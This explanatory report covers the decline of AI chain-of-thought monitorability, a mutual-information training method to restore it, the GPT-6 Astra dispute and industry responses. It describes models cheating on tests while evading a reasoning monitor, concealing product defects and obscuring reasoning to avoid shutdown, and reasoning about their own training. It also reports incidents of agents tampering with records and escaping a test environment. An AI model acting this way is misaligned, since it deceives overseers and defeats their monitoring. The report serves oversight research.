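*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, can make reasoning easier to monitor. The gains in monitorability were negligible when the training tasks were excessively hard, and training with longer contexts could reduce them even when it improved performance. These limits are discouraging for frontier agents, because developers want them to do long, difficult work.

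OpenAI forecasts from these results that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor, because lower perplexity and more reinforcement learning also make models more capable. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki had already told reporters in September that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder.

The team calls its two measures imperfect proxies because both concern what a model can do. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and OpenAI's earlier *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. A model with little control over its reasoning isn't necessarily easy to monitor. It could learn not to mention its cheating, as one did in Google's small training run, without becoming good at following instructions about its reasoning. The measures are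 therefore more useful as warnings than as estimates of how much misbehaviour a monitor will miss.

### How much of it developers could undo

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows why the cause matters. In September, the technology publication The Information reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and might have made its reasoning less transparent. According to Mills, OpenAI disputed the report and said that Astra does write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this wasn't intentional. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater capability, not to its architecture or any direct training pressure on its reasoning.

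If The Information is right, OpenAI could recover some monitorability by going back to an older design, but it would lose some performance. If OpenAI is right, it has no single decision to reverse, and the next capable model will probably have the same problem whatever its design. The November study found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because Astra's changes may not have.

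Developers could slow part of the decline in monitorability by changing what they reward in training or by filtering model-written data, but neither would affect the part that comes from better pretraining. To offset that part, they would need a way to make models easier to monitor as their other abilities grow.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, Qualcomm AI Research and Mila at the University of Montreal propose a training stage to make a model's chain of thought easier to monitor. It rewards the chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows. They reason that ordinary training shapes a chain of thought to help produce a good answer, so it can discard details that a monitor needs to predict what the model will do.

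The measure behind the reward is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt X, a chain of thought Z and an output O, it is

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the output for someone who has read only the prompt, and the second is what remains after they have also read the chain of thought.

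To estimate this, the researchers have the model attempt each prompt several times. They then use the model itself to calculate how probable each output would have been after every chain of thought in the group. The reward for an attempt with prompt x, chain of thought z and output o is

r = (1/L) × [ln p(o | x, z) − ln p̄(o | x)],

where L is the length of the output in tokens, p(o | x, z) is the probability of the output after its own chain of thought, and p̄(o | x) is its average probability after all the chains of thought in the group.

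Suppose the online shop's agent makes four attempts to repair the discount codes. In two, it writes that it will cheat by copying the expected dates into the program so that the tests pass. In the other two, it writes that it will correct the time zone. For simplicity, treat each output as one token. If the agent cheats with probability 0.9 after the first plan and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.5. An attempt that cheats after announcing it scores ln(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.59, and one that cheats after planning to correct the time zone scores ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −1.61. If all four chains of thought had contained only "I'll fix the expiry problem" and the agent had cheated half the time, every attempt would have scored ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.

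An honest repair after an honest plan also earns a reward of 0.59, because the reward depends only on how well the reasoning predicts the output. The agent follows its plan 90 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 ≈ 0.37. This average is the mutual information between the plan and the output. It is the amount by which reading the plan reduces uncertainty about the output, from about 0.69 to 0.33, allowing for rounding.

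The calculation uses only the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label the cheating, and it could help with kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for. The training also doesn't include a monitor that the model could learn to fool. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a forum summary also titled *Monitorability Is Trainable*, present this as a way to avoid "training against the monitor". Earlier researchers rewarded monitors' accuracy directly, with limited and inconsistent gains.

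A model could earn the reward in a useless way, for instance by starting its reasoning with "Right" when it was about to cheat and "OK" when it wasn't. The text would predict the output perfectly, but only for a reader who knew the code. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by limiting how far training can change the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. If the model used to cheat half the time after "Right", training it to cheat nearly every time would incur a penalty. They also concentrate training on the least informative three-quarters of the attempts, so that training can't succeed just by improving reasoning that was already clear.

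### Repairing damaged reasoning

The team tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, each for a different reason.

In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to reason more briefly. Another AI model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and readable it was. On a set of difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 as the reasoning got shorter. A further training stage recovered 56 per cent of this loss while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length. Two other AI judges also rated the reasoning higher after this stage. But the original loss was small, and the recovery was less than 0.2 points.

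The other two experiments involved worse behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to write programs that passed those tests but failed hidden ones. The researchers also used a version of GPT-OSS-120B that acted as a customer-support assistant. They had used synthetic documents to teach it to conceal product defects, and then to teach it that its reasoning was monitored and that it could be shut down if the reasoning revealed the concealment. It learned to obscure its reasoning even though the documents contained no examples of this. A developer could conceivably teach a model the same thing by accident, by training it on articles about how companies monitor AI.

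| Measure | Before the new training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating programs the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Support replies that denied a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The combined effect is larger than any single row shows. Before the new training, about 85 in every 100 programs cheated undetected, compared with about 17 afterwards (0.266 × 0.626 ≈ 0.17). Undetected denials in the support task fell from about 34 in every 100 replies to fewer than 2. Training the programming model simply to write more produced reasoning of about the same length, but the monitor then caught only 3.9 per cent of the cheating.

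Much of the improvement came from better behaviour. A model's reasoning can become a better guide to its output in two ways. The model can admit what it was going to do anyway, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or it can switch to a different plan and carry that out, which they call replacement. The programming model mostly switched to plans that already led it to write correct code, and the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose from 11.2 to 48.6 per cent. These results are therefore a less direct test of whether the method could expose a model that keeps misbehaving. The monitor's catch rate is more relevant to that question, and it caught only 37.4 per cent of the remaining cheats.

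The repair was also incomplete in the support task, where the model had denied defects in only 0.7 per cent of replies before it was trained to conceal them. The limit that discourages private codes may be partly responsible, because it keeps the model's responses to its own reasoning close to those of the damaged model. When the researchers removed the limit, the denials stopped, but in the programming task false alarms rose to 20.1 per cent and the share of correct programs fell by more than half.

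### Improving models that nobody had damaged

A frontier developer would want to use such training on a model that is working normally. The researchers tested this on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with about 7 billion parameters, using three sets of harmful requests. A monitor read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the final answer would be safe. The researchers measured the monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe answers and its accuracy on unsafe ones. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The training raised balanced accuracy from 63.8 to 74.6 per cent on one set, from 68.1 to 73.4 on another and from 64.5 to 69.8 on the third.

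Linear probes of the model's activations also improved on all three sets, which suggests that the training changed more than the wording. The chains of thought became slightly shorter, so the monitor's gains didn't come from having more to read.

Even after training, the monitor misclassified between a quarter and a third of the answers on this measure. On one set, it fell from 57.7 to 53.9 on a score that combines how many unsafe answers it finds with how many of its warnings are right. Unsafe answers had become rarer in that set, which tends to make warnings less reliable.

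The researchers also checked whether the written reasoning influenced the answer. They looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer when added to the reasoning so far. In a model with about 20 billion parameters, the share of chains of thought with at least one such passage rose from 24 to 32 per cent on prompts with a hint favouring one answer, and from 15 to 18 per cent on prompts without the hint. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these increases may be due to chance.

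### Whether this would work on the models AISI tests

None of the models in these experiments is close to the frontier, and none was working as an agent on a long project. The method needs more computation as the number of attempts grows, because the training system has to score every output after every chain of thought. Eight attempts at a prompt produce 64 combinations, and 32 attempts produce 1,024. Agents are harder still, because each action changes what happens next. Anwar and colleagues say that sampling and scoring alternative continuations takes increasing computation in multi-step tasks, and they suggest research into ways of estimating mutual information that need less.

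They also don't yet know how well the gains would last through further training. If later training undid them, a developer would have to repeat the stage each time it updated the model, or always run it last.

The formula also implies that the method should work less well on misbehaviour that a certain prompt always triggers than on misbehaviour that varies between attempts. Suppose the shop's agent copies the customer database in every attempt at a certain prompt, whatever it has written beforehand. The theft is then predictable from the prompt alone, so the agent gets no extra reward for revealing it. It could still earn a reward by predicting details that do vary, such as the name of the copied file. Rewarding information about the output is therefore not quite the same as rewarding information about the harm.

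More importantly for AISI, the method doesn't restore the model's need to write out its reasoning. A model that can plan a theft without writing can still do so after the training. The training can make the model more inclined to share its plan, or make its output depend more on what it has written. The experiments provide some evidence of such dependence. Cutting the reasoning short changed the outcome more after training than before on the programming and support tasks, but not on the safety tasks. Even where the dependence grew, the model had learned it in training and might lose it again, unlike a model that can't do the task without writing.

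The training could still help by making models more inclined to share their reasoning, since developers will have to rely more on volunteered reasoning if no-CoT capability keeps rising. A model can have this inclination and still be able to conceal information. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. Anwar and colleagues want researchers to track the inclination to share separately from the ability to conceal, and to test whether their method reliably strengthens that inclination. So far, they have found no meaningful rise in CoT controllability after the training once they account for the length of the reasoning. The training therefore doesn't seem to teach concealment, but it wouldn't remove the control that a model like Astra already has over its CoT.

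The proposal also conflicts with some of AISI's advice, because the mutual-information reward acts on the chain of thought itself. In May, Taylor and his colleagues recommended that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that this evidence remains an independent check. OpenAI has similarly committed to not putting direct optimisation pressure on the chains of thought of its frontier models, as The Decoder reported.

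The case for an exception is that the reward doesn't favour innocent-looking text. In the shop example, a model that announces a plan to cheat and then cheats earns as much as one that works honestly. But the worry behind AISI's advice still applies. Once a developer has trained a model to produce reasoning that predicts its outputs, a high score for that reasoning is no longer independent evidence that the model is open. The developer would need to test the model with monitors and kinds of misbehaviour that weren't used in training. Anwar and colleagues themselves warn that a strong benchmark result could create misplaced confidence in reasoning that fails under other monitors or in real use.

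### Two questions that divide the experts

The experts AISI interviewed for its May report disagreed about whether latent reasoning, in which a model passes its internal state along instead of writing text, will become the normal way for frontier models to think. If it did, a developer could still ask a model to explain itself in words, but the model wouldn't need those words to do its work.

OpenAI's finding that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning gives developers a reason to move in this direction. But text has practical advantages, because engineers can read it when a model goes wrong and developers can use one model's written reasoning to train another. Whether developers move away from text depends largely on how much latent reasoning improves performance and whether they see the loss of monitorability as a drawback. Taylor and his colleagues add that future systems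 might store memories in less readable formats or keep updating their own parameters between sessions. An agent's memory could therefore stop being text even if the agent still reasoned in words.

A related disagreement is about how far models will come to use concepts that people don't have, and how much that would matter. This affects how well we could monitor models through their activations, the main fallback if they stop reasoning in text. A probe can look for deception only if something in the activations corresponds reasonably well to what people mean by deception. Taylor recommends measuring whether a model's concepts change during reinforcement learning and whether this makes such tools harder to build afterwards.

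The experts also disagreed about whether training a model to be easier to oversee will carry over to real use. The question applies to both the mutual-information method and confessions, in which a developer trains a model to report its own misconduct. A behaviour may fail to carry over simply because the new situation is different. In the brevity experiment, the repair training used science questions. It recovered 56 per cent of the loss on similar questions, 42 per cent on a broader set of subjects and 24 per cent on competition mathematics. Training on more varied tasks would probably reduce this drop.

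Variety may not help if a model games its training, behaving as the training rewards so that it can behave differently later. Such a model might write open, informative reasoning when it thought it was being trained and leave things out once it was in use. The developer would see good results throughout training. The ability to recognise a test, which AISI has found in recent models, could also help a model recognise training.

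In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI reports that the model sometimes reasoned about its own training during reinforcement learning, including how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. It sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes asked for an output to be left out of training. Some of this may have been a well-meant attempt to keep mistakes from being reinforced. But a model with goals its developers would reject could use the same reasoning to protect those goals.

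OpenAI's examples make it risky to assume that any model will behave in use as it did in training, though they don't show that this model's openness in training was false or that it behaved differently in use. A developer could test for a difference by comparing a model's reasoning in training with its reasoning on realistic tasks that it has no reason to connect with training. This comparison would be most useful for models that can't yet tell training from use, so developers have a reason to make it before models get better at recognising training.

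## How developers and researchers have responded

Most of the public argument about falling monitorability took place before AISI published its December documents. As of 5 December, three days after publication, there appears to have been no public reply from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo Research or any named researcher outside AISI. The UK government published the findings through AISI but doesn't appear to have commented on them separately. ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) quoted no reactions in its article of 3 December.

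Three days is a short time to answer a technical report, so the lack of replies isn't evidence that anyone accepts or rejects the findings. On 3 December, the same week, Anwar and colleagues posted a summary of their related method for training models to be easier to monitor, but they didn't present it as a response to AISI.

Developers already knew that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor, because some of the evidence was their own and OpenAI had published AISI's first results for GPT-6 Astra in September. Statements by developers and researchers that autumn are therefore the best guide to their views, though they were reacting to Astra and a series of incidents, not to AISI's report.

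### What OpenAI acknowledged in September

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it included the model's lower monitorability in a short list of the most important things to know about the launch. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is "less likely to include incriminating information" in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack quoted the model card as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models".

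OpenAI qualified the warning, noting that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

The second point is weaker than it looks, because a model can receive fewer flags either by misbehaving less or by revealing less. In an invented example, Sol misbehaves 100 times and a monitor flags 90 of those cases, while Astra receives 45 flags. Astra misbehaves 50 times if the monitor still catches 90 per cent of cases, 75 times if it catches 60 per cent, and 100 times, as often as Sol, if it catches 45 per cent.

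*Astra is hard to monitor* makes a similar objection to other parts of the model card, where OpenAI uses Astra's chain of thought as evidence that the model is well aligned. It accepts that results based on Astra's behaviour don't have this particular problem. OpenAI's monitors did well on plainly harmful actions, so much of the fall in flags for those actions probably reflects a real improvement. The fall would be weaker evidence of improvement for misbehaviour that shows mainly in the reasoning.

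OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the release to caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results alongside Astra's evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

OpenAI also warned that if future models lost monitorability at a similar rate, it would "soon have significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors". According to the commentary, OpenAI should have lost much of that confidence already. This criticism is fair for sandbagging, since OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch Astra doing it. But OpenAI's results give it more reason to treat detecting openly destructive actions as a problem for future models.

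In the card's most concrete commitment, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to situations outside its training. The commentary calls this vague, and OpenAI hasn't said what the limit is. A rule that a monitor must catch at least 95 out of 100 staged thefts, for example, would let outsiders see when a model had failed. Without a number, OpenAI can test a model first and then decide whether it exceeds the limit.

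### How OpenAI's staff explained the decline

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the essay *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". He gave some of the causes that he and colleagues had examined in November, such as better pretraining. He also gave one that is harder to measure, which is that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, and this blurs the boundary between text it trains and text it tries to leave alone.

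For example, the online shop's agent might stop halfway through a repair to tell the programmer what it has found. A developer has good reason to reward a clear and tactful message. But the agent could learn from this reward to write with a reader in mind, and start doing the same in its reasoning, even though nobody had scored that reasoning.

Tomek Korbak spent several weeks looking for the cause while he was at OpenAI. He reported that Astra's control over its chain of thought had increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. Across several generations of models, this control was strongly correlated with how capable the models were without a chain of thought. If the two abilities tend to rise together, monitors could lose evidence faster than expected from either measure alone.

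### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the risk of losing control of the model separately from the risk of misuse. Its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A model that hid its ability in these areas could mislead the company about a serious danger.

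Google and OpenAI each used their own tests to compare a new model with their earlier ones. Both reported that the new model was harder to monitor, but because the tests were different, the results don't show which company's models changed more.

凤凰网科技 names Google and OpenAI as developers whose findings support AISI's, but mentions no similar statement from Anthropic, whose Mythos 5.2 had the highest rate of unnoticed escapes in AISI's sandbox test. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic disclosed a related problem in a risk report, saying it had accidentally put training pressure on its models' chains of thought. Anyone who relies on those chains of thought therefore has reason to test them again.

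### The alarm over Astra's design

The strongest reactions that autumn came after The Information reported that OpenAI had used a looped design, also called recurrent depth, in Astra. Some researchers feared this was a step towards "neuralese", their nickname for latent reasoning.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He thought Astra probably still relied partly on written reasoning, but he mainly feared that OpenAI would extend the technique until models' reasoning was almost entirely hidden. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios that the lack of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face", referring to the July breach.

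Greenblatt, who helped investigate that breach, said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The agents had tried to interfere with their own records, and he argued that they could much more easily have left an elaborate false account if they had been able to plan this without writing anything down. Another researcher, Alex Mallen, doubted that the investigators could have uncovered half of what they did without the chains of thought.

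Four hours after the story appeared, Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 took, say, 100 sequential steps to produce each token, Astra would take at most 200. He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting "a race into unmonitorability". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons didn't depend on the architecture.

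Some critics then changed their minds about the design. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true". After Pachocki replied, Larsen welcomed the news that the increase in depth was minor, and urged companies to go no further until they had much better tools for aligning models and understanding their internal states.

### Whether people overreacted

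A researcher who posts as xuan had argued from the start that people were "updating way too negatively". Looped models had existed for years, xuan wrote, and don't do away with the chain of thought. They allow somewhat more computation before each token, much as adding layers to an ordinary model would. xuan promised to reconsider if Astra did the equivalent of about 100 full passes through a model for each token. Pachocki's figure is far below that, and *Astra is hard to monitor* concludes that xuan was right.

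xuan's argument is persuasive about the architecture, but it doesn't remove the evidence that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI and AISI measured what the model could do, and those results stand whatever caused them. When AISI first tested Astra, for the model card, it estimated that the model could solve mathematics problems of about 30.9 minutes without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. If Astra's design contributed little to this, as OpenAI says, something else has to explain an increase of more than eightfold.

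According to the commentary, greater general ability probably doesn't fully explain the result, since Astra's performance elsewhere would suggest a figure of 5 to 9 minutes. The commentary calls the unexplained remainder "dark matter" and lists possible causes, including the looped design, other changes to training, and accidental pressure on the chain of thought. AISI warned that Astra may have trained on the test problems, which would be a less worrying explanation for part of the gap.

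The 5-to-9-minute estimate is one writer's reading of the trend, so the size of the unexplained part is very uncertain. The writer nevertheless hopes OpenAI is wrong about the cause, because a decline caused purely by greater capability would be the hardest to fix.

### Calls for a shared limit

OpenAI's critics and its own staff both called for a shared limit on how hard to monitor a model may become. Korbak wanted the leading companies to commit never to train a frontier-scale model that people can't monitor. Jasmine Wang, who was at AISI when Bengio and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper, called for several companies to commit to avoiding neuralese. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help set an industry standard, which he said would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

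Micah Carroll of OpenAI argued that companies have a reason to want such a limit because the same small amount of remaining misalignment can do more harm as models become more capable. Carroll expected monitorability and control to become "a major bottleneck for responsible AI development quite soon".

The commentary predicts that the bottleneck will eventually constrain irresponsible developers too, because nobody will want to use a system that has become unreliable and that they can't check. But it warns that this may happen too late, because a model could seem reliable for months and attract many customers before anyone discovered what its monitors had missed.

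Nobody outside OpenAI could check Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth when he made it. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy writer who now appears to work for OpenAI, compared the dispute to arguing on social media about a public company's finances instead of reading its audited accounts. He wanted legislation that would have independent experts examine developers' architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. Pachocki likewise proposed safety standards that developers would have to meet to continue development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

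Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, agreed about audits but was more forgiving of the public alarm. Until auditors have the access they need, he argued, people will keep arguing on social media, and even careful people will sometimes get things wrong. The episode supports both of them, since public pressure led OpenAI to publish a useful technical statement within hours, but readers still had to trust the company that it was accurate.

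### Accountability after an incident

Governments and courts may also need to know why an agent acted as it did. In their Lawfare article of 18 November, Winter and Cullen O'Keefe connected the loss of monitorability to accountability for harm that AI agents have already done. They began with incidents from 2026, including the Hugging Face breach, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May, a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department, and an episode in which Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses.

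In the case of the false tip, a record of the agent's actions alone wouldn't show whether it had mistaken the police website for part of a simulation, misunderstood its instructions, or knowingly given false information to complete its task. Each of these problems would need a different fix, and which one occurred affects how far the developer should have foreseen it.

One objection to this argument is that courts don't need to know what an agent was thinking. A legislature could make the developer or the operator pay for any harm an agent causes, whatever the reason. The law already treats some dangerous activities this way, under strict liability. Someone whose server an agent had damaged would need to prove only that the agent did it. Companies would have a financial reason to keep their agents under control, and could decide for themselves whether readable reasoning was the best way to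 do so.

This would work reasonably well for the incidents on the list, because people discovered them and traced them to particular developers, but badly for harm that nobody notices. If an agent secretly weakened a safety experiment, no victim would know to bring a claim. Compensation is also a poor remedy for a disaster too large for any company to pay for. The objection therefore weakens the case for requiring readable reasoning everywhere, but the case remains strong wherever agents do work that is hard to check or could cause irreversible harm.

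### AISI's access to new models

In September, AISI's access to American models came into doubt. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies not to share their latest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The companies launched those models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September.

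According to Politico's sources, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it on the grounds that the developers were American, and said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company had confirmed the report to Kelly by publication. Kelly also noted that this was the second time in a month Anthropic hadn't submitted a model to AISI.

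On this account, the White House wanted American testers to go first, not to shut AISI out permanently. AISI's December results include a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off, so at least one American developer, Anthropic, has shared a new model with AISI since the dispute. The results also include DERWENT, but AISI hasn't said who made it, so its inclusion doesn't show whether OpenAI has shared one too. 凤凰网科技 mentions no results for the three models in the September dispute.

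Even a delay can limit AISI's testing. AISI had limited time with Astra before its release and, according to the model card, "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". If AISI has to wait for another government to finish, it may have to choose between a few quick tests before release and fuller ones after customers have started using the model.

AISI could test a model after its public release, but it would see much less of the model's reasoning, because ordinary users get a summary at most. In AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of those summaries were missing. With Astra, AISI could read the raw chain of thought. It found that the model wrote in a more compressed style than its predecessors and used unclear phrases more often. It also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less readable later in long tasks.

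The missing summaries could also make AISI's own work less safe. Since the incident it reported in August, AISI has introduced real-time monitoring of its cyber evaluations. It planned to use summaries of the models' reasoning to monitor such tests, and warned in Astra's model card that gaps in the summaries could undermine that monitoring.

Access to only some models would make the trend harder to interpret, because AISI couldn't tell whether progress had been steady or sudden. Suppose a developer releases five models in a year, and AISI tests only the first and the last. It finds that the difficulty of the problems they can solve without writing has risen from 3 minutes to 30. If the models in between would have scored 5, 9 and 17 minutes, that would suggest steady progress that no single decision could reverse. Scores of 3, 4 and 4 would instead suggest that the developer changed something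 in the last model that it could change back.
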